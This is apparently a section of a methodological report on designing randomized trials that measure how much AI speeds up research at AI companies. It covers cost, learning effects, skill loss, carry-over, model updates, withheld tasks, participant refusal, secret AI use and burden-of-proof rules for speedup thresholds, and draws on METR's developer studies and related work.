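Chan and colleagues rate trials of AI research as moderately feasible for companies. They want each trial to compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The main work they list is recruiting people with the right expertise, designing a standard way for them to work with AI, and running the different conditions on matching sets of tasks. Adding the AI-only condition takes little extra work if human results already exist. Repeating the trial later is harder because the next group of people may have different skills. They give no estimate of the work in hours.

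A trial's labour cost depends heavily on whether the company needs the work anyway. If the tasks are invented for the trial, every hour is an extra cost. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher, the 2,500-hour trial in the table would cost about $370,000 in labour.

If the tasks are real work, the company mainly loses the time that AI would have saved in the AI-disallowed arm, which is *n* × *L* × (1 − 1/R). For the same trial, that is about 490 hours, or $74,000. The loss per task grows as AI improves. Distinguishing a 3x speedup from 2x takes fewer total hours than distinguishing 1.5x from 1x, but the company loses twice as many hours. Recruitment, training and paperwork take additional time, which was less than five hours per developer in METR's 2025 trial.

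Chan and colleagues also suggest using these trials to check whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. This is a subgroup comparison, so it would take many working hours. If AI made capabilities research 1.8 times as fast and safety research 1.2 times as fast, detecting the difference with 40-hour tasks would take about 10,000 hours. For companies unwilling to pay for trials, they mention researchers' own estimates of their productivity as a substitute that takes less effort but is less objective.

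## Learning effects and models that change during the trial

A trial with long tasks can take months. In that time the participants gain experience with AI, and the AI itself may change. Four processes can shift the measured speedup:

| What happens | Effect on the measured speedup |
| --- | --- |
| People get better at using AI | It rises during the trial, so the average is below the eventual speedup |
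| People lose practice at working without AI | It rises, because AI-disallowed tasks take longer |
| What people learn on AI-allowed tasks carries over to AI-disallowed tasks | It can rise or fall |
| A new model replaces the old one | It usually rises, and the average describes neither model |

Adding participants does not remove any of these effects. Numbers below without a named source were calculated assuming a task noise σ of 0.62 in both arms, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

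### Getting better with the tool

Suppose AI will eventually make every participant twice as fast, but only after some practice. On a person's *k*th AI-allowed task, the log speedup is:

ln 2 × (1 − exp(−*k*/5))

The 5 is an assumption about how quickly people learn. It gives a speedup of 1.13x on the first task, 1.55x on the fifth and 1.93x on the 15th.

If everyone does 15 tasks in each arm, the average log speedup is 0.49, so the trial would typically estimate a speedup of about 1.6x. With ten participants, a typical confidence interval would run from 1.4x to 1.9x, and the trial would have a 79% chance of ruling out 2x. That conclusion would be correct for people's first 15 tasks but wrong for staff who have used the tool for months. Recruiting more people would make that mistake more likely, because the interval would narrow around 1.6x.

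The team could instead ignore the early tasks or let people practise first. The table compares these options when each person does 30 tasks in total.

| Tasks used | Average speedup | Standard error, relative to using all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 in each arm | 1.64x | 1 |
| Last 10 in each arm | 1.81x | 1.22 |
| Last 5 in each arm | 1.90x | 1.73 |
| 10 practice tasks with AI, then 10 in each arm | 1.93x | 1.22 |

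Keeping only the last five tasks gives an estimate close to the final speedup of 2x, but the interval for ten people would run from about 1.5x to 2.4x. Dropping the early tasks is still worthwhile if the team wants to know the final speedup, because with three or more participants, the estimate from the last five tasks would typically be closer to 2x than the estimate from all 15.

Practice works better because it doesn't waste any AI-disallowed tasks. It takes little time when tasks are two hours long, but ten practice tasks of 40 hours each would take a researcher ten weeks.

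If the team fitted a learning curve to all the data and already knew how quickly people learn, the standard error for the final speedup would be about 1.3 times that of the simple comparison. If it had to estimate the pace of learning from the same data, the standard error would be about 2.2 times that of the simple comparison, larger than from dropping the first ten tasks in each arm. Both figures assume that everyone learns at the same pace.

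The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also worried about differences in skill. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift from a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. The interviewees' remedies included introductory training, testing people's AI skills during recruitment, balancing the arms by experience, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. These measures make the comparison fairer and clarify whom the result describes, but they can't show what today's novices will achieve in six months.

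### How little METR's trial could show about learning

Becker and colleagues looked for learning effects in METR's 2025 trial, where only 44% of the developers had used the Cursor editor before. METR trained the developers at the start and gave them feedback during the trial. The slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience. It was also similar when the analysis excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks by each developer, and it showed no clear change over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use.

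This is some evidence against rapid learning, but the trial could easily have missed such learning. The difference between the effects of AI in the first and second halves of the trial has a standard error of about 0.16, twice that of the overall effect. The trial could reliably detect a change only if the speedup multiple grew by a factor of at least 1.56, for example from 0.8x to 1.25x. If every developer had followed the learning curve above and done eight tasks in each arm, the multiple would have grown by a factor of only 1.27, and the trial would have had about a 32% chance of detecting that.

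The evidence beyond 50 hours is even weaker. The apparent 25% reduction in completion time, equivalent to a 1.33x speedup, came from one developer and disappeared once a second developer corrected his reported experience. Even without the correction, a 1.33x estimate from one person with eight tasks per arm would have an interval from about 0.7x to 2.4x.

A convincing comparison of experienced users and beginners would need many more people. Suppose the speedup is 1.25 times as large for experienced users as for beginners, the effect spread τ is 0.3 within each group, and everyone does eight tasks per arm. Detecting the difference would take about 59 people in each group. It would still be unclear whether experience caused the difference, because people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it.

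*Echoes of AI* reports a 30.7% reduction in median completion time with AI and an estimated speedup of 55.9% for habitual users. But the participating developers worked in the way they preferred during this part of the experiment, so habitual users may have differed from the others in ways other than experience.

A better way to study learning is to randomly assign some participants to receive training. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote significantly better prompts after one 60-minute session with an AI tutor. This suggests people can learn some useful skills quickly, but the study did not compare the tutor with other ways of learning, and better prompts don't necessarily lead to faster work.

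### Losing practice at working without AI

Becker and colleagues also point out that heavy AI users may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful. Suppose a researcher in full practice works 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it. If, after a year of relying on AI, her unaided work takes 20% longer, a trial would measure a speedup of 1.8x, although she produces no more with AI than before.

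The 1.8x multiple describes how much the company's research would slow if it withdrew AI tomorrow. If a threshold compares the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, 1.5x is the better figure, because researchers in a world without AI would have stayed in practice.

Most of the recent evidence concerns skills that people fail to acquire rather than skills they lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI assistant, using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 17 percentage points lower (p = 0.010). The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is plausible because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

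The trial found no significant difference in completion time (p = 0.391), but with 26 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Four people without AI reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the recorded times probably understate how much AI helped.

Speed and quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used AI. The four who left all the coding to AI averaged 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, but the pattern suggests that people who finish fastest in a short trial may learn the least from it.

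*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had been selected for elite competitions. The study covered far more people over a much longer period than Shen and Tamkin's trial, but it had no random assignment, so AI use might slow learning, or people who are learning slowly might turn to AI more often.

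Small samples are a problem here too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis of students with different patterns of AI use, which was too small to detect any plausible effect. Researchers have also looked for skill loss in medicine. The physician-researcher Yuichi Mori told *Scientific American* that more studies are needed to confirm it and that there is no established remedy.

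None of this shows how much slower experienced AI researchers become at unaided work. A company could find out by timing its researchers every year on a few standard tasks without AI, preferably starting before they come to rely on it.

### Carry-over from one task to the next

When each participant works in both arms, an AI-allowed task can affect the AI-disallowed task that follows. If AI explains an unfamiliar part of the code, that next task may go faster, which makes the measured speedup too low. If the participant lets AI do the work and learns nothing, the next task may take longer than it would have after a task done by hand, which makes the measured speedup too high.

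The best direct evidence comes from arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials in which online participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone solved three more without AI. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group. But the analysis excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and participants with AI could meet that threshold without understanding fractions. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group.

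The second experiment excluded participants based on a test given before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019). AI use therefore affected unaided work after only about 15 minutes. The participants received a fixed payment and faced no penalty for skipping problems, so they had less reason to persist than a professional would. Developers with years of experience in a codebase also have much more knowledge to fall back on.

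Medical researchers often deal with carry-over by adding a washout period, a break that lets the effect of one treatment fade before the next begins. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) used a 15-minute break between tasks with and without Copilot. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled medical data with and without AI, 28 days apart, and 17 of the 68 people missed the second session. A month-long break might be practical once, but not between each of 30 tasks. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) adds that waiting may not help if the first treatment permanently changes how people behave, and learning is such a change.

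A team could look for carry-over by comparing AI-disallowed tasks that came after an AI-allowed task with those that came after an AI-disallowed one. This test is weak, because with 50 tasks of each kind it would reliably detect carry-over only if carry-over lengthened tasks by about 40%. The team would also have to randomize the order of tasks, whereas METR's developers chose their own order.

*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) recommends reporting how much carry-over a conclusion can withstand. Suppose a trial with METR's standard error of 0.079 finds a speedup of 2.5x, with an interval from 2.1x to 2.9x. If carry-over had made AI-disallowed tasks 7% longer, correcting for it would lower the bottom of the interval to 2x, so the claim that the speedup exceeds 2x depends on carry-over having lengthened those tasks by less than 7%.

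Randomizing people instead of tasks would prevent this kind of carry-over, but it wouldn't remove the effect of people having lost practice before the trial began.

### Freezing the model or letting it change

A team can use the same model version throughout a trial. This gives a clear answer about that version, but it may be out of date by the time the results appear. For example, Shen and Tamkin published their trial in January 2026, but the assistant they tested used GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024.

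Letting participants switch models keeps the trial closer to current practice but makes the result harder to interpret. In METR's 2025 trial, developers sometimes chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o1 instead of Claude, so the 19% slowdown is an average over several models. In a hypothetical trial with 400 tasks in each arm, if the speedup were 1.5x for the first half and 2x after a new model arrived, the estimate would be about 1.7x, with a narrow interval of 1.6x to 1.9x that excludes the speedup from either model.

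Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison can remain fair if everyone receives an update at the same time, although the trial then measures a changing system. The problem is more serious if people in the same arm use different versions without the team knowing. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.

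How much this matters depends on how long the trial takes. METR's developers spent only about 31 hours each on their tasks, but they fitted the tasks around other work, and the trial ran from February to June 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in that period, about three months apart.

Suppose a company adopts a better model every two months, and 20 of its researchers work on a trial full time. The table converts the working hours calculated earlier into calendar time.

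| True speedup and comparison | 2-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x against 1x | 1 day | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 3x against 2x | 1 day | 2.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1.6x against 2x | half a week | 10 weeks | 40 weeks |

Trials with two-hour tasks would finish long before the next model arrived. A trial with week-long tasks would probably still be running when the next model arrived if the true speedup were close to the threshold. Every trial in the table with month-long tasks would still be running then. If the researchers spent only a quarter of their time on the trial, even the three-week trial would take 12 weeks.

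The practitioners mainly recommend that AI developers guarantee access to a fixed model version for the length of a study and label every version clearly. This should be easier for an AI company that studies its own models than for outside researchers. One interviewee also suggested phased rollouts, since companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If the company randomly chooses who gets a new model first, it can compare those people with colleagues who still use the old one.

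Such comparisons could keep an older trial result up to date. Suppose a trial has found a 1.5x speedup, and a new model raises it to 2x. If the company assigns tasks at random to the old or new model, it needs about 73 tasks with each to detect the improvement. Multiplying the original 1.5x by the measured improvement gives the new model's speedup, so the company doesn't need another AI-disallowed arm.

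But the errors accumulate. If the first trial and each later comparison each have a standard error of 0.079, the combined standard error after three new models is 0.158, and the interval extends a factor of about 1.36 above and below the estimate. People also need enough practice with a new model before the comparison, or the model will look worse than it is.

A very short trial avoids the problem. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment at an IT services firm in India. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with a weaker Claude model, or with a choice of weaker and stronger ones, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks. The researchers can compare the two AI groups to measure how much access to a stronger model helps. They also tested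 everyone's AI expertise beforehand to see whether it increases the benefit.

The registration contains no results. The experiment scores people's code instead of timing them, and it lasts a single day, which is too short to show how the benefit grows with practice. Testing the next model would also require recruiting people again. The baseline, in which the models attempt every task alone, would be much easier to repeat.

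## Refusal to work without AI and other errors that more data cannot remove

An AI-disallowed arm requires people willing to work without AI, and by late 2025 METR was finding them hard to recruit and keep. Its second study of developers collected more than three times as many tasks as its first, but METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds developers up.

Numbers below without a named source are calculated assuming a task noise σ of 0.62 in both arms, 5% significance and 80% power, unless stated otherwise.

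### METR's second study

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones. The 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As in the first trial, they described each task before random assignment and recorded their own time.

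Several things had changed, however. METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects. More open-source developers were also using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision.

| Developers | Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Speedup multiple (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
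| First trial, 16 people | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second study, 10 returning | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second study, 47 new | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

The returning developers' interval includes a speedup of 1.5x, but the new developers' estimate is nearly six standard errors away from it. If random error were the only problem, a 1.5x speedup among the new developers would be practically impossible. However, METR (2026) believes the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the study.

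A confidence interval covers only random error, which shrinks as a trial grows. Bias is the gap between a trial's estimate and the true value that would remain however large the trial became. The standard error for the new developers is about 0.063 on the logarithmic scale. If the bias were 0.2 on that scale, so that the study tended to find 1.04x when the true speedup was 1.27x, the typical total error would be 0.210. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it only to 0.205.

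### Withheld tasks

When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, because being told to do them by hand would be too painful.

Suppose all of a team's tasks take equally long without AI. AI makes half of them 1.1 times as fast and the other half 4 times as fast, and people withhold the second half from the trial. Across all the work, the total-time speedup is 2/(1/1.1 + 1/4), or about 1.7x, and the geometric-mean speedup is 2.1x, but the trial contains only the tasks with a 1.1x speedup.

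| Tasks per arm | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 1.7x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.64x to 1.89x | 63% |
| 25 | 0.78x to 1.55x | 27% |
| 50 | 0.86x to 1.40x | 5% |
| 100 | 0.93x to 1.31x | 0.1% |
| 400 | 1.01x to 1.20x | practically none |

The smallest trial is the least likely to mislead about the total-time speedup, because its interval is wide enough to include almost any value. With 400 tasks per arm, the team would have a precise estimate of 1.1x and could wrongly rule out a total-time speedup of 1.5x.

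METR's study was probably less distorted than this example. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and METR thinks only a minority of tasks are missing. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, 10% would be missing. For the new developers' geometric-mean speedup to be 1.5x, AI would have to speed up the missing tasks by about 40x. If 30% of tasks were missing, a speedup of 3.5x on those tasks would be enough.

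But counting tasks understates the problem if the withheld ones are long. Suppose a developer withholds one task for every ten she submits. Each submitted task takes 2 hours by hand, while the withheld one takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If AI cuts the time for the submitted tasks by 4%, the trial would find a speedup of 1.04x. But all 11 tasks together take 40 hours without AI and about 21 with it, so the speedup in total time is 1.9x.

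How much AI helps with the withheld tasks is also uncertain. Developers withhold tasks where they *expect* a large speedup, but in the first trial they expected AI to save time and it slowed them down. AI did relatively better on the tasks where they expected the largest speedup, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown. TFD reanalysed the data with assumptions that deliberately favoured a high speedup and got only 20%, or about 1.25x if this means 20% less time.

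### Developers who decline to take part

METR also lost some developers entirely. A growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose themselves. One original participant was torn between wanting to help update the evidence and liking AI too much to give it up.

Suppose a company has 60 researchers and 15 refuse to take part. The other 45 have a geometric-mean speedup of 1.3x. If the 15 would have had a speedup of 3x, the figure for the whole staff is 1.6x. The company can't know the refusers' speedup, but if it assumes a value between 1x and 5x, the staff-wide speedup lies between 1.2x and 1.8x. Persuading five refusers to join would narrow that range, but giving the 45 participants more tasks would not.

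METR thinks that higher expectations of AI are the main reason for the refusals, but that the pay cut probably contributed. A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose a developer would do a task anyway, unpaid and with AI. If she enters it into the study, she is paid for every hour she works, but has a 50% chance of having to work without AI. If she expects AI to make her R times as fast and the study pays *w* dollars an hour, her expected pay for each expected extra hour of work is *w* × (R + 1)/(R − 1).

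| Speedup the developer expects | Pay per extra hour at $50 | Pay per extra hour at $150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | $550 | $1,650 |
| 1.5x | $250 | $750 |
| 2x | $150 | $450 |
| 4x | $83 | $250 |
| 10x | $61 | $183 |

For a developer who values her time at $150 an hour, the study is a very good deal at an expected speedup of 1.2x, whether it pays $50 or $150 an hour. She would withhold every task with an expected speedup above 2x if it paid $50, and none if it paid $150. This assumes that she finds work without AI just as pleasant as work with it. Some of METR's developers clearly did not, and one compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

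AI company researchers may be even harder to persuade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey of the company's researchers about what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By the first answer, taking agents away from a team of 20 for three months would be about as bad as losing eight people. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that managers would resist a long trial with a large AI-disallowed arm.

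### Secret use of AI

People who agree to work without AI sometimes use it anyway. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, because anyone with internet access can use AI, while patients who don't receive a new drug can rarely get it elsewhere.

If people secretly use AI on a share *c* of the AI-disallowed tasks and get its full benefit, those tasks no longer differ from AI-allowed ones. This dilution shrinks the average log difference between the arms from ln R to (1 − *c*) × ln R, so the number of tasks needed to show that AI helps at all grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*)². METR found AI use on about 6% of the AI-disallowed tasks it checked in its first trial. At that rate, a trial would need 13% more tasks, and at 30% it would need about twice as many.

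The consequences are worse when the trial has to compare the speedup with a threshold. The table assumes a true speedup of 2.5x and a threshold of 2x.

| Share of AI-disallowed tasks done with AI | Speedup the trial converges on | Tasks per arm to confirm "above 2x" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.5x | 122 |
| 6% | 2.4x | 214 |
| 12% | 2.2x | about 470 |
| 20% | 2.1x | about 3,800 |
| 30% | 1.9x | impossible |

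Once the share passes 24%, the trial's estimate converges on a number below 2x. With a large enough trial, the result would then be a confident finding that the speedup was below the threshold when it was above it.

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues told one group of freelance developers not to use AI and later asked which resources they had used. Seven admitted to using AI tools. If 53 others remained in the group, as planned, the seven were about 12% of those in the group who completed the study. The true share could be higher, since people don't always admit to breaking rules.

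Jost and colleagues excluded the seven, which is common practice but can introduce a new bias in a trial that measures time. People are probably most tempted to use AI on tasks that are going badly. Suppose the true speedup is 2x and people use AI on the 10% of AI-disallowed tasks that would have taken longest relative to expectations. Dropping those tasks makes the AI-disallowed arm look too fast and lowers the measured speedup to about 1.8x. Keeping them gives about 1.9x, even though people did them with AI.

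If the team knows *c*, it can also correct the estimate by dividing the log speedup by 1 − *c*. This works only if AI helps as much on the tasks where people cheated as on the others, and it increases the standard error by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*).

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring AI use and rewarding compliance. Some studies could offer an amnesty at the end, letting participants admit to using AI without penalty. This is cheap and gives the team an estimate of *c*, though the estimate is probably too low.

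The team also has to decide what counts as AI. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so every comparison is with some earlier technology. If the AI-disallowed arm can use a search engine with AI-generated answers, the trial measures only the speedup from adding other AI tools. That figure may be useful, but it could be lower than the speedup over having no AI.

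### Unfinished tasks, parallel agents and changed work

Some of METR's developers left AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, which causes a different bias from withholding tasks. A withheld task is missing from both arms, but when developers abandon only AI-disallowed tasks, similar tasks remain in the AI-allowed arm, and the regression can still compare their times with the forecasts. The estimate is therefore biased only if the abandoned tasks would have taken longer than forecast. That seems likely, as with the long tasks discussed earlier, and it makes unaided work look too fast.

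When agents run while the developer does something else, it is unclear which minutes to count. In the earlier example, a 2-hour task takes 70 minutes from start to finish with an agent but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. The speedup is 1.7x if she waits for each task to finish, about 3.4x if she can keep two tasks going at once, and 12x if she always has something equally useful to do meanwhile. If some developers record 70 minutes and others 10, the trial's result will fall between 1.7x and 12x. Developers who switch back and forth may also forget which task they were working on. If the other task is AI-disallowed, checking on the agent can interrupt it and make unaided work look slower than it is.

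METR's February 2026 post treats timekeeping as a smaller problem than refusals and withheld tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, lists refusals, withheld tasks and parallel agents as reasons this kind of trial is "now unreliable".

A team could avoid timing individual tasks by randomly allowing or forbidding AI for whole days at a time and measuring how much work people finish. But people might then save the tasks that suit AI for the days when it is allowed. To prevent this, someone else would have to set the order of the work.

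AI can also change what people produce. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their code differed between the arms, or that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests. If a developer takes 3 hours in either arm but also writes thorough tests when she has AI, the trial records no speedup even though she has done more. If she spends less time checking AI-written code and leaves more bugs in it, the trial overstates the benefit.

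AI also changes which tasks people choose, and this is harder to deal with. Suppose AI lets a researcher build an interactive chart in 1 hour that would have taken her 10 hours by hand, a 10x speedup on that task. If the chart is worth only 2 hours of her time, she would never have built it without AI, and the value of her work in that hour has only doubled. METR (2026) therefore asked AI users separately about "speed", meaning the difference in how long tasks take, and "value", meaning what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

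Participants know which arm a task is in, so their expectations can affect how they work. Someone convinced that AI is essential may put less effort into an AI-disallowed task. Paskov and colleagues report that teams often can't hide the use of AI from participants, but can hide it from the people who assess the results. In a trial of research speed, a reviewer who doesn't know which arm a task belongs to could hold tasks from both arms to the same standard. This would help with differences in the quality of the work, but not in how much effort participants put in.

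### METR's proposed redesigns

METR is considering four changes to its trials, along with approaches without random assignment, such as questionnaires and records of AI use. Each change reduces some of these errors, but usually makes the trial less powerful, more expensive or less realistic.

One option is to run shorter, more intensive trials, since people may accept a week of partly working without AI more readily than several months of it, and the team can supervise them more closely. A shorter trial need not lose much statistical power. In a 40-hour week, one person could do about 12 two-hour tasks in each arm if the true speedup is 1.5x. With an effect spread τ of 0.3, about eight people would be enough to detect that speedup, and about 25 would be enough to show that a true speedup of 1.6x is below 2x. But a one-week trial can't include month-long projects, and the practitioners interviewed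 by Paskov and colleagues warned that short, tightly controlled studies may not reflect how people really use AI.

Higher pay makes people more willing to submit tasks where they expect a large speedup, as the pay table shows. If METR returned to $150 an hour, the same money would buy a third as many hours, and the standard error would increase by a factor of 1.7. For 800 tasks with a σ of 0.8, the margin of error would grow from about 12% to 21%. The larger margin is worth accepting if higher pay prevents an error anything like the gap between 1.1x and 1.7x in the earlier example. METR could also randomly offer some developers $50 and others $150. If the better-paid group submitted different tasks and showed a larger speedup, that would give some idea of the bias at the lower rate.

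Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the work that suits AI best, but they could still refuse to take part or give up halfway. Their forecasts for fixed tasks would also be less accurate than their forecasts for their own tasks.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes paying engineers to do the same set of tasks with each new coding agent, with no engineer doing the same task twice. It estimates that 50 one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields like AI research. A company could time engineers on the tasks without AI once and reuse those times, so it would not need to recruit people to work without AI again.

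With one attempt per task in each condition and a σ of 0.78 (METR's figure for different people on the same task), such a comparison could reliably detect speedups of about 1.55x or more. But any error in the original times would affect the result for every later model. The engineers would also no longer be randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so a difference in skill between the old and new groups could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

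The last option, assigning each developer to use AI either always or never, requires far more people, as calculated earlier. METR also expects it to make refusals worse, since half the participants would have to give up AI entirely.

Jost and colleagues encountered such a refusal in their pilot study, where one of three freelancers withdrew after learning that they would have to work without AI. In the main study, they hid from participants that the research concerned AI and that there were several groups. This can work for a two-hour freelance task, but a company would find it much harder to hide a months-long trial from researchers who can see that their colleagues still have agents.

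A trial could also disallow AI for a smaller share of tasks, an option that is not on METR's list. METR's developers objected to doing half their work without AI. Detecting a 1.5x speedup takes about 74 tasks with an even split, 37 of them without AI. If only 20% of tasks are AI-disallowed, it takes about 115 tasks, but people do only 23 of them without AI. At 10%, it takes about 204 tasks, 20 of them AI-disallowed, so going below 20% adds many tasks to the trial and spares people very little unaided work.

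### METR's later pilot without an AI-disallowed arm

METR has since tried a fixed task in which everyone used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), a preliminary research note, describes the trial. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

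This design avoids much of the refusal problem, because people are probably more willing to use an older model than no model at all. Fixing the task also prevents withholding. METR counts only active human time, which avoids confusion over how to record an agent's running time but leaves out any difference in waiting time or computing costs.

But the 1.8x is Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 on a single task, so it can't be compared directly with a threshold for speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no speedup, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. To find out which is closer to the truth, METR would still need people willing to spend eight hours on the task without AI.

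## Turning a trial result into a decision about a threshold

Suppose a company runs a trial as precise as METR's first one, with a standard error of 0.079, and estimates a speedup of 1.6x. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4x to 1.9x. If the company has promised extra safeguards at 1.5x, this result doesn't settle whether it must introduce them, because the interval includes speedups above and below 1.5x. The company's rule therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

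Numbers below without a named source are calculations. Unless stated otherwise, these calculations assume a task noise σ of 0.62 in both arms, 80% power and no bias from withheld tasks or other causes. At that noise level, a standard error of 0.079 requires about 123 tasks per arm.

### Two burdens of proof

The company could act only if the data show that the speedup is above the threshold. Alternatively, it could act unless the data show that the speedup is below it. If "show" means that the 95% interval excludes the threshold, an estimate of 1.6x leads to these decisions:

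| Threshold | Act only if shown above | Act unless shown below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x | no action | action |
| 2x | no action | no action |

The whole interval is below 2x, so the burden of proof doesn't affect the decision at that threshold, but it does at 1.5x. A company that acts only if the trial shows the speedup is above 1.5x would need an estimate above 1.75x to act, while a company that acts unless the trial shows the speedup is below 1.5x would need an estimate below 1.28x to avoid acting.

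The next table gives the chance that each rule leads to action at a threshold of 2x, again with a standard error of 0.079.

| True speedup | Act only if shown above 2x | Act unless shown below 2x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x | practically 0% | 5% |
| 1.6x | practically 0% | 19% |
| 1.8x | under 0.1% | 73% |
| 2x | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2.2x | 23% | 99.9% |
| 2.5x | 81% | practically 100% |

The rules also give companies different incentives about trial size. Under the first rule, a company with a true speedup of 2.5x would have a 25% chance of having to act if the trial had only 25 tasks per arm, compared with 81% in the larger trial. A company that wants to avoid acting would therefore prefer a small trial. Under a rule that requires action unless the data show that the speedup is below the threshold, it would prefer a larger one, because at a true speedup of 1.6x, cutting the trial to 25 tasks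 per arm would raise its chance of having to act from 19% to 75%.

Wastewater regulation offers a working example of a reversed burden of proof. To check whether a facility's discharge is toxic, laboratories expose small organisms to it and compare them with a control group. The traditional analysis assumes that the discharge is not toxic, so an imprecise test can let a harmful one pass. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) developed an alternative that assumes toxicity unless the data show otherwise. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) specifies two effects and an error rate for each:

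- If long-term exposure reduces the organisms' response, such as growth or reproduction, by 25%, the test should declare the discharge toxic at least 75% of the time.
- If the reduction is 10% or less, the test should declare it toxic no more than 5% of the time.

The allowed rate of missed toxicity ranges from 5% to 25% depending on the test, and EPA calls such choices "regulatory management decisions". EPA's *Module 6* (2024), part of a training course, says the reversed burden gives facilities a reason to produce good data, because better data can only help a facility whose discharge is harmless. It also warns regulators and facilities not to choose the statistical method after testing begins.

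The conference paper *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* argues that the approach increases the risk of false permit violations, in which harmless facilities fail the test. Some increase is hard to avoid because a discharge with a 20% effect is below the 25% limit but difficult to distinguish from one at the limit.

A speedup rule could take the same form. For example, it could require that the company have at least an 80% chance of acting if the true speedup is 2x or more, and at most a 5% chance if it is 1.5x or less. That would take 58 tasks per arm, and the company would act on any estimate above about 1.8x. The rule would show how much risk the company accepts of failing to act on a large speedup and of acting on a small one, though it would still fail if the trial were biased.

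### What lower error rates cost

The sample-size formula given earlier includes the significance level, so a stricter standard of proof requires more tasks. The table assumes a true speedup of 2.5x, a threshold of 2x and a company that acts only on proof. A false alarm means concluding that the speedup is above 2x when it is exactly 2x.

| Chance of a false alarm | Equivalent two-sided significance level | Tasks per arm | Relative to the usual standard |
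| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 206 | 1.7 |
| 2.5% | 5% | 122 | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 96 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 20% | 70 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 40% | 44 | 0.36 |

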